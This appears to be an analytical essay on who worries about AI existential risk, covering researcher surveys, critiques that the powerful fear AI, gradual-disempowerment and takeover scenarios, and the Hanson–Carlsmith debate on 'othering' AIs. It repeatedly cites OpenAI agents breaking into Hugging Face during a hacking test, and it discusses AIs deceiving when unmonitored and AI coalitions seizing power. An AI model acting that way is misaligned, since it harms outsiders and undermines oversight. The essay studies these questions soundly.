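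The nearest thing to a census of the advocates is a survey of effective altruists, who overlap with the AI safety field but are not the same group. Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that about 71% were men and 76% were white, which fits Crawford's 2016 description fairly well. But AI research as a whole is even more male. Grace estimates in *FAQ*, a defense of her surveys of AI researchers, that women make up around one in ten of the authors she contacts. A field that draws on computer scientists will be mostly male whether or not its members worry about AI.

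### The probabilities researchers give

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

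*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and 2023 results for the central question, which asked how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a way just as lasting and severe.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
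| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents did so across three pooled versions of the question, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. "Over half" is therefore only just accurate, and the change from the year before is smaller than the doubling of the median makes it look.

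A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% does not necessarily want restraint. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In the 2023 round, 59% of the respondents who were pessimistic on balance still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

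### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London got a seemingly opposite result. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, with little difference between academia and industry. More people complained about hype (5.1%).

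The two results are compatible because the questions are different. If 100 researchers each thought there was a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity and a near certainty that it would cause widespread fraud, all 100 might say fraud when asked what worries them most. A headline could then report that no researcher is mainly worried about extinction, even though all 100 would say 10% if asked for its probability.

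AI Impacts' respondents, who gave a median of 10%, showed a similar pattern. When the survey listed possible problems for the next 30 years, 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. But 46% is far more than 3.4%, which shows how much the answers depend on whether people pick from a list or have to think of a worry themselves.

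Karanam counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the three come to at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall under several headings. At that maximum, worry about losing control of AI would come close behind misinformation, though more than nine in ten researchers would still have thought of something else first.

Still, one might expect a person who sincerely believed there was a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying to mention it. Some respondents may not because they think the danger is far in the future or is somebody else's specialty. Others may have given a number because they were asked for one, without giving it much weight in their lives.

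*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Five risks stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took practical precautions, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and the centralization of power. These figures should not be read as probabilities of extinction, because "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane season can cause losses that large.

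### Whether the survey exaggerates

Several researchers criticized AI Impacts' 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many took a "doomer" perspective and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't describe how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funders, which include Open Philanthropy and another effective altruist organization.

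Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to some of the questions but not to the one about extinction, since "future AI advances" leaves open whether machines ever surpass people. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. In 2023, one random group of respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. Another group, asked only about those outcomes resulting from human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. TheWider question includes the narrower one, so its probability can't be lower, and respondents were evidently not calculating. The forecasts of progress have the same weakness. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work produced medians more than 69 years apart.

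Grace mostly addresses a different suspicion, that worried people were more likely to fill in the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. The team offered respondents about $50 each so that uninterested people would answer too. About 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, so the unconcerned did not drop out when extinction came up. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so long preoccupation with extinction does not explain their answer.

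She concedes that people who work on AI safety probably answered more often than others, and that some skeptics refused on principle. A small informal poll suggested that perhaps one in ten nonrespondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high. If it is right, and all of these people would have put the risk at zero, they would make up 8.5% of the mailing list, given a response rate of 15%. If the remaining nonrespondents resemble the people who answered, the median for the whole list would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers she received, which was still 5%.

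The 2024 median of 10% is less reliable. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so even a slight overrepresentation of worried researchers could have raised the median to that level. It is reasonable to say that a typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, but unwise to insist on 10%.

For comparison, people who attended a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. People interested enough in the subject to attend can answer very differently from researchers. Self-selection may also make researchers' answers more optimistic, since people who spend their careers on AI may be more hopeful about it than others. Grace found that researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and that those who did gave higher median probabilities of catastrophe. A more representative sample might therefore be more worried,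 and this evidence suggests that the worry isn't peculiar to the West.

Grace says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to flatter anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to put it back for a donor. This answers the charge of dishonesty, but not the milder charge that people who share their funders' outlook will find it natural to ask about extinction. The UCL team did not mention extinction to its respondents, and few raised it. But Grace notes that UCL's response rate was only 4%, so its figures need at least as much caution as hers.

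### Staff at the AI companies

Employees of frontier developers are probably scarce in Grace's sample, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences she draws names from. Their views are known mainly from those who speak publicly. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. It also quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who was worried about the pace and about several ways AI could go badly without causing extinction.

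The nonprofit Palisade Research then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, a number he finds absurdly high. He stays at DeepMind because he believes his work reduces the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

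Palisade admits that the people it interviewed are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, members of safety teams are overrepresented, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews show that some people who know the technology closely are seriously alarmed, but not how common that alarm is among their colleagues. Company staff have also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", so the demand for a slower pace now goes beyond individual resignations.

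### The wider coalition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, signed this one too. Other signers included Steve Bannon, the populist strategist and former Trump adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

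Ideology alone doesn't easily explain this list. Bannon has campaigned against transhumanism for years and employs an editor on his show to cover it, so his views are unlikely to come from the movements in Gebru and Torres's acronym. Benanti's objections come from Catholic thought about human dignity. Both men can agree with effective altruists on a prohibition without sharing their goals for the future.

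The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes similarly broad calls for federal action in Washington in 2026, from Bannon on the right to Sanders on the left. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence outright. Sanders has attacked billionaires throughout his career, and such a pause would hurt Anthropic's shareholders.

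"Affluent white men" fairly described many of the loudest voices in 2016, and it still fits much of the professional core and nearly all the large donors. It does not fit the researchers who studied in Asia and give higher odds of catastrophe than their colleagues, or the left-wing and religious opponents of superintelligence. Some of the new names, including a prince, are plainly elite, but they belong to a different elite, and most have no known stake in an AI company.

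A broadcaster, however, can sign a statement in a minute and never mention it again. The staff who write the statement, brief senators and test models need salaries, and most of that money still comes from a handful of technology fortunes. The campaign would shrink quickly if Moskovitz and Tallinn stopped giving.

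## Who has power to lose to AI

Many of the people who warn about AI are rich or influential, and some critics think this explains why they warn. On this view, people who run things fear a rival for control, while everyone else has little control to lose. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Most people already live under rulers, employers and markets that they do not control.
2. If AI systems took over, these people would exchange one set of masters for another.
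3. The loss would therefore fall mainly on those who hold power now.
4. So fear of AI's power is mostly the fear of the powerful.

Few writers defend every step, but several well-known ones have supplied parts of it.

### Versions of the argument

Crawford's remark, excerpted by Boing Boing in 2016, suggests the argument with the image of an "apex predator". An animal at the top of the food chain has nothing to fear until a bigger one arrives, while the animals below it have always had to run from predators. But the image fits the conclusion badly, because a predator strong enough to eat the old one could eat the other animals too.

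A year earlier, the psychologist Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, traced the fear to male psychology. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection gave some male primates an appetite for dominance, but in his view a machine would have no such appetite unless somebody built it in. He found it telling that few people who predicted disaster imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to rule anybody.

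People who worry about AI agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and they rely on this point when they say that a brilliant system could pursue a worthless goal. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system whose only goal is to finish a task can have a use for money without any alpha-male drive to dominate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking a hacking test. Pinker also expected progress slow enough to keep humans "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". That is a claim about engineering, and the psychology of the people who doubt it has no bearing on whether it is right.

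In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) blamed capitalism for the fear of AI among tech billionaires. He discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields, and wrote that such a machine grows exponentially and crushes its competitors, as every tech start-up wishes it could. He thought the billionaires' fear was probably genuine, but that they had seen nothing wrong with ruthlessness when they practiced it themselves and worried only that someone else might be better at it.

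Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that a resemblance doesn't show whether the danger is real. For example, fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't make them impossible.

Chiang's comparison may even support the worry. He says that corporations do harm because the market rewards them for ignoring their employees' better judgment. If so, organizations made up entirely of people can pursue a goal past the point where it makes sense, and corporations are building the most capable AI. Chiang expects a truly intelligent system to consider whether its plan is a good idea. But if Pinker is right about goals, its answer would depend on the goals it already had.

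Chiang has since said in an interview that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). Employees have at least as much reason for that fear as their employers do.

A recent version of this argument concerns professionals rather than billionaires. In *Why The Elite Class Wants You to Fear AI*, Bouzid (2026) says that "the so-called 9.9%", the affluent class just below the very rich, are uncomfortable with AI because it spreads skills that used to require the right schooling and contacts. A warehouse worker who sees what is wrong with the shift schedule can now build a tool to fix it, and someone who has a good idea but writes clumsily can get help with the pitch.

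These are real benefits, but Bouzid offers no evidence that professionals worry about AI because they might lose their advantage. In the American survey by Palm and colleagues, people with more schooling were slightly more supportive of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with resentment among the credentialed. Bouzid himself calls the public focus on AI's risks justified, and thinks AI almost inevitably becomes a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of giant corporations.

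### What people without power could lose

Whether most people have little power to lose depends on the kind of power. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things, and describes three losses that AI could bring:

- **Domination**, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, such as power they can use against those people's interests.
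- **Incapacitation**, in which people lose the capacity to build a good life, including food, shelter and friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement**, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes.

A bus driver has almost no say in where civilization goes, and her employer may already dominate her, so a president would lose far more than she would in both respects. But incapacitation would take away her home, wage and family as surely as it would take away his, though he could probably hold out longer.

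If humanity went extinct, a billionaire would lose more property than a driver, but both would die. The world has a few thousand billionaires and about eight billion other people, so nearly all the dead would be people with little power.

The argument is stronger if the AI that takes over would be kind. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it, and a prisoner in a labor camp might reasonably welcome almost any change in who is in charge. But this assumes that the AI would care about the prisoner, and people who worry about AI doubt that it would care about anyone.

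AI systems could also become powerful without people losing anything. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, and her patients gain years of life. Bales therefore rejects the inference that people must lose power if AI gains it, because it confuses the power to do things, which everyone can gain at once, with domination, which always has a victim. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire great power without caring about human welfare, and then asks what else would have to be true for people to lose power.

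AI systems might dominate people to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. This would require abilities in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't subdue people, and a vastly superior one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. Force would also have to serve the system better than trade, which is far from certain because people might retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled.

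The other possibility is that AI systems would take resources that people need, or change the world until it no longer suited people. A system can have a use for land whether or not the people living on it are useful or dangerous, so the Goldilocks zone doesn't matter here. The risk depends on how much the system needs for its task. Advising on a single stock trade within the next minute takes very little, but a system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

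Bales thinks the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals of this unlimited kind. He is skeptical of those assumptions and considers the arguments for them speculative. But neither possibility would mainly hurt elites, because a system that wanted human labor would have to control the people who do most of it, and in a contest for food and land, the poorest people would be the first to go without.

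### How rulers could stop needing people

Bales leaves aside the possibility that people could lose power without AI systems trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from why governments and markets now serve ordinary people as well as they do. Some of the reasons are deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is dependence, since until now nobody could run an economy or a state without large numbers of people.

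Rulers have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A king who wants a large army has to recruit from the villages, and he can't treat them so badly that the soldiers turn on him. A government that lives on taxes from skilled work has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think such needs did much to bring about public education and wider political rights. Dictators depend on people too, since their police can refuse to fire on a crowd. The economy also depends on people. Pay for labor has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies mostly earn money by selling to people who earn wages.

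AI could end this dependence through ordinary competition, even if nobody wants that result. Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, including management. A company that keeps people in charge would then lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and planners would fall behind its rivals. Parents and employers would see less point in training people for work that machines will soon do, which would make the machines even more attractive.

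As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people need. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies' profits. Automated surveillance and weapons let them keep order without relying on many people to obey orders. Teaching children to read and respecting protests then place demands on governments but bring them little that they need. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them.

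In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably in a booming economy they no longer control. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, a government funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can ignore most citizens as long as they buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families. The precedent is mixed. Qatar gives its citizens generous benefits and little political voice, which looks closer to the milder outcome. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments also support pensioners, whose labor they don't need, partly because pensioners vote. Strong institutions can evidently protect people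 the state has little use for. But no oil state has yet been able to replace its police and civil service with machines.

The process would hurt the weak first because they have the least to fall back on. Someone who owns shares in AI companies still has an income after wages collapse, but someone who has only her labor loses both her income and her bargaining power. The government could tax the companies and pay her an allowance, but she would then depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer depended on her. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that redistribution shifts the burden instead of removing it.

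Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that once elites can get what they want from machines, they will have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. They may even see no point in the masses existing, though he presents this as an unlikely extreme. If he is even partly right, some of the people who now hold power could gain more of it, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues expect the owners to lose control eventually as well, when markets become too fast and complicated for any human to direct.

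Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* reaches a similar conclusion about citizens in general, that those who lose economic relevance will lose political relevance too. Butterick is the kind of professional Bouzid has in mind, a lawyer and programmer who took AI companies to court after finding his own works in their training data. He has an obvious interest, but his argument is about people with far less to protect. As a rough measure of how much the American government still needs its workers, he notes that in 2023 it got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and another 36% from payroll taxes.

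All this depends on AI continuing to improve until it can do nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed many workers, those workers would keep much of their leverage.

### Handing over power lawfully

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He thinks a peaceful transfer of power to AI would be far less objectionable than a violent one. He set out his reasons in 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a forum thread he has added to over the years. He doubts that any single system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their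 work for property, much as genetically enhanced people probably would. He argues that people could end up better off because trade benefits both sides.

Barnett also thinks such systems would probably be conscious and share many human concepts, having learned from human writing. He would be content to give them some control of the future, as we do with children who may not share our values. He objects to AIs taking power by force, but thinks a voluntary handover through law and commerce would probably be good, or at least neutral.

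One reply is that a lawful process can still ruin people. For example, AI systems might buy up farmland for other uses without breaking any law, and people could go hungry. Barnett agrees that this would be terrible but considers it unlikely, because automation would make it cheap to provide for everyone. People could live on dividends, interest, sales of their assets, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives, or jobs in which customers prefer a human being. His critics answer that such jobs would be few, and that if most people lived on welfare or charity, they would have lost their bargaining power.

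That answer is persuasive, because the sources of income on Barnett's list are unevenly spread. Dividends, interest and proceeds from asset sales go to people who already own assets. Everyone else would depend on the generosity of the state or their relatives. It also matters who hands over the power, because a company that replaces its staff with AI does so voluntarily, but its staff may have had no say.

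Trade would protect people only while they had enough to offer. Economists point out that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by trading, because the stronger party is better off concentrating on what it does best and trading for the rest. This guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but the exchange might not pay enough to live on.

Barnett's peaceful outcome also requires AI systems to keep obeying the law once they are strong enough to break it. He was encouraged that GPT-4 seemed more law-abiding and ethical than many people, and he suggested that each generation of AI could help check a slightly smarter successor. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied in the thread that in experiments this kind of chain had helped on chess puzzles but not in training chatbots. The break-in at Hugging Face is another reason for caution.

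### Luddites, emperors and presidents

People with little power have resisted technology in the past for practical reasons. The Luddites were English textile workers, many of them highly skilled, who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816 because employers were using the machines to cut wages and replace trained workers. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent in thousands of troops.

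The weaker side lost again when California growers adopted the mechanical tomato harvester, a case Butterick takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Only large growers could afford the machine. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

People at the top have also blocked technology, even though a ruler strong enough to keep out a useful machine could presumably let it in and tax the profits. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains the refusal by the political replacement effect. A new technology can make it easier for others to push the ruler out, and he would then lose the tax revenue.

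In their model, rulers block innovation only when their power is under threat and they face little political competition. Suppose, for example, that staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler if he forbids railways and 110 if he allows and taxes them, and that losing power is worth nothing. His best choice then depends on how railways affect his chances of staying in power.

| Ruler's position | Chance of staying without railways | Chance of staying with railways | Expected value without | Expected value with | Choice |
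|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly entrenched | 99% | 98% | 99 | 107.8 | Allow |
| Threatened, with little open competition | 90% | 60% | 90 | 66 | Block |
| Facing strong open competition | 50% | 50% | 50 | 55 | Allow |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an entrenched ruler has little to fear from railways. A ruler facing open competition may lose office anyway, and refusing something useful would only help his rivals. Rulers between these two extremes are the ones who gain from blocking them. Blocking is more likely when power is worth more, and less likely when a foreign enemy threatens, because a backward country may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialized in the 19th century while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back. Russia began building railways in earnest only after its defeat in the Crimean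 War.

The model implies that resistance to AI should come from insecure rulers who face little competition and expect AI to strengthen their opponents. Neither of the two leading AI powers fits that description. American politicians face fierce competition, China's Communist Party is firmly entrenched, and each country regards the other as a threat. Trump refused a slowdown in September 2026 and China's leadership was hostile to the idea, which fits the model. AI may also empower different people than railways did. Railways helped merchants and workers who might challenge an emperor, whereas the AI systems Kulveit and colleagues describe would help a government manage without its subjects.

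Outside government, having power to lose is less clearly linked to worrying about AI. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who have plenty of power to lose, are paying to fight strict AI laws, while most Americans, who have much less, think AI is developing too fast. Both facts count against the idea that it is the powerful who fear AI. But Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who are rich and influential, have all backed a slower pace. Much of their influence comes from AI, so blocking AI outright would be unlikely to preserve it. A slowdown that applied to everyone might suit them better, since it could keep the current leaders ahead.

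Some academics dispute the danger without offering a theory about who worries about it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport thinks the Anthropic employees who warned of extinction are wrong about the technology, because nobody knows how to build the machines they fear.

The powerful people who welcome AI may also be wrong about what it will do to them. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Samurai from the southwest had led the revolt that overthrew the shogun in 1868, using imported guns. The government they set up introduced conscription in 1873, and by the end of 1876 it had abolished the samurai's stipends and banned most of them from wearing swords in public.

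## Whether worry about AI is fear of change

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks humanity has benefited from people's failure to foresee where change would lead. The samurai who overthrew the shogun, for example, did not foresee what the new order would do to them. In the first of two essays in the spring of 2023, Hanson argued that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. People usually dismiss detailed pictures of the future as science fiction, but chatbots made one such picture hard to dismiss. Hanson thinks this is why so many people suddenly wanted governments to hold AI back.

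Others have made the accusation in a few words. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called the alarm about AI a moral panic. Hanson argues for the accusation in steps that readers can check.

### Descendants with alien values

Hanson compares AI with our own descendants:

1. Human cultures are very plastic, so people who grow up in different societies can hold very different values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
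3. Those rates will rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.
4. Our descendants will therefore soon have values, beliefs and habits very unlike ours, with or without advanced AI.
5. Some of them will arrive while we are still alive, and they will be more powerful than we are.
6. People who dread AI mostly do not dread these descendants.
7. So they are reacting to how different AI seems, and how vividly they can picture it, rather than to the prospect of powerful beings with other values.

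The world economy now doubles about every 20 to 25 years. If it grew fifty times faster, it would double about every six months. If culture sped up by the same factor, values would change as much in ten years as they now do in five centuries. A woman could live to see her grandchildren regard her morals as we regard those of people who burned heretics.

Hanson's readers most feared an AI catastrophe in which a single system rapidly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He sees three main differences between that and the future he expects anyway. The first is that humanity's successors would be machines instead of descendants born to and raised by parents, which he doubts can matter much. The second is that the change would be faster, which he finds implausible. He accepts the third, that a lone victor would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete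 humans.

The link between values and the economy in step 2 is loose. Support for same-sex marriage among American adults rose from about 25% in the mid-1990s to about 70% in the early 2020s, while the economy grew at an ordinary pace. Parents kept loving their children through the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. The values that matter most here, such as not killing one's elders, may also be stable.

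A bigger problem with step 3 is that it is hard to see what, other than AI or something close to it, would make the economy grow fifty times faster. Raising and training a worker takes about 20 years, so a workforce of ordinary humans can't double every six months. Hanson's best-known forecast, in his book *The Age of Em*, is of "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers and can be copied as easily as software. He counts ems as human, but many people who dread AI would dread them too.

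Hanson says that audiences become deeply uncomfortable when he describes the world of ems. This supports his view that vivid pictures of the future frighten people. It also weakens step 6, because people who recoil from both ems and AI are not singling out AI. They may fear change in general, or they may have noticed that both futures put them at the mercy of much stronger beings.

### What voters would have blocked

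Hanson gives nuclear power as an example of the public stopping a technology it could picture. He says that fifty years ago people thought they saw a nuclear future unusually clearly, and in effect voted against it.

Nuclear power is a poor example of a popular veto, because Americans who voted on it mostly rejected restrictions. In June 1976 Californians rejected, by about two to one, a measure to restrict nuclear plants, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. Austrians did vote narrowly in 1978 against opening a plant that was ready to run. In the United States, rising construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity did much to end the building boom, and utilities were canceling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Still, public fear made plants slower and harder to build in many countries. Coal often took their place and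 has killed far more people per unit of electricity, so nuclear power is a fair example of a harmful fear.

Nobody can check how people would have voted on other past changes. A farmer in 1900 who foresaw the whole 20th century might have refused it because of the world wars, or accepted it because of antibiotics. He could also have chosen among the changes, keeping the refrigerator but rejecting the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Hanson's claim that voters would have blocked progress assumes that they would have had to accept or reject it as a whole.

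His conclusion also depends on change having been good on balance. He states this as a condition, and in his second essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in Quillette, he concedes that humanity may just have been lucky so far. He even says a proposal to let central powers control change worldwide may be worth considering, though he thinks AI is not the fundamental problem there.

### Othering

The second essay attributes worry about AI to prejudice as well as fear of change. Othering means treating a being as an outsider owed less trust or concern because it differs from one's own group. Hanson says that people do this when they expect a conflict and want to present a united front. He adds that for the past few centuries they have usually done better by trading with former enemies than by isolating them. Most people now disapprove of othering foreigners, or even animals, but he finds that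 othering AIs is becoming respectable. He blames a dislike of the idea of a metal mind and a fear of change made worse by ignorance about what future AIs will be like.

The charge of prejudice depends on AIs not being especially dangerous, so Hanson explains why he expects them to behave well. He expects many organizations to supply competing AIs. Because makers and customers will choose how the systems act and bear most of the harm from mistakes, they will test and monitor the systems closely. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from the owners, and would mostly hurt the organization concerned. Where outsiders could suffer more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

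Hanson grants that a coalition of AIs and their human allies might seize other people's property, and that most humans might then die. But he says any coalition with enough force could try this, including one of working adults who decided to kill retirees and take their savings. He thinks law and self-interest are the main things preventing such seizures, since whoever starts one may be the victim of the next.

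The comparison with retirees leaves out one reason workers don't rob them. Workers expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in a rule that protects the old, whereas AIs will not become human. Hanson could answer that AIs will become obsolete when newer models arrive, and that a coalition of AIs that robbed humans would teach its successors to rob it. Whether this would restrain AIs depends on how much they care about surviving and whether they see humans and outdated AIs as being in the same position.

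In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously and reconstructs it in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary favoritism toward their own kind.

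Carlsmith accepts that concern about AI involves fear of an uncontrolled "other". He also worries that humanity will treat AIs horribly, and thinks people concerned about AI risk give this too little attention. But he denies that the leading people worried about AI are prejudiced against silicon minds. He describes people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for a worldwide shutdown of AI research, as generally willing to care about AIs' welfare, at least if AIs can be happy. Some differences also justify fear, and it is not bigotry to be wary of someone who, unlike you, likes murdering people.

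The dispute therefore depends on the middle step, a factual claim about what AIs would do and value. Fearing AIs more than our grandchildren is reasonable if AIs are more likely to kill us, and unfair otherwise.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly on the facts. Companies will train AIs to fit into jobs that humans do now, but a system can do a job well without sharing the values of the people who used to do it. Hanson anticipates this objection and answers that humans also behave oddly in unusual situations and deceive when they can get away with it, which is why employers test and monitor them. Testing and monitoring work while the employer is stronger. Carlsmith also objects that laws and social pressure may no longer bind AIs once the AIs hold most of the hard power, such as weapons.

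The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during the kind of testing that Hanson relies on, which shows that a developer's tests can harm outsiders. The developer had the power to stop the systems afterwards, though, as Hanson would expect.

Another argument for Hanson's side comes from a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, who pointed out that othering includes treating the members of a group as all alike, and that many stories of AI takeover assume that AIs will side with one another against people. Intelligent humans could in principle band together and subdue everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from intelligence and anyone a plotter approaches might expose the plot. AIs with different makers and tasks may be just as divided. Another commenter answered that division among AIs helps people only if many of the AIs are reliably on our side, since people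 could fare just as badly among AIs that fought one another. The agents at Hugging Face did cooperate, but they came from one company and were working on the same test, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether rival systems would cooperate.

### If Hanson is right about our descendants

Hanson wants people who worry about AI to relax about it, since they are relaxed about their descendants. They would be just as consistent if they worried about both. Carlsmith concludes that if the human future really would drift into values we would find worthless, anyone who cares whether the future is worth having would have a reason to exert more control over it.

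Hanson argues that the ancient Greeks would have disliked much about us, and that we are glad they didn't fix our values to match theirs. Carlsmith replies that this gladness proves nothing, because almost any being is glad to have the values it has. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. He would instead ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't fixed our values. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have persuaded him that it was wrong. In that case, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

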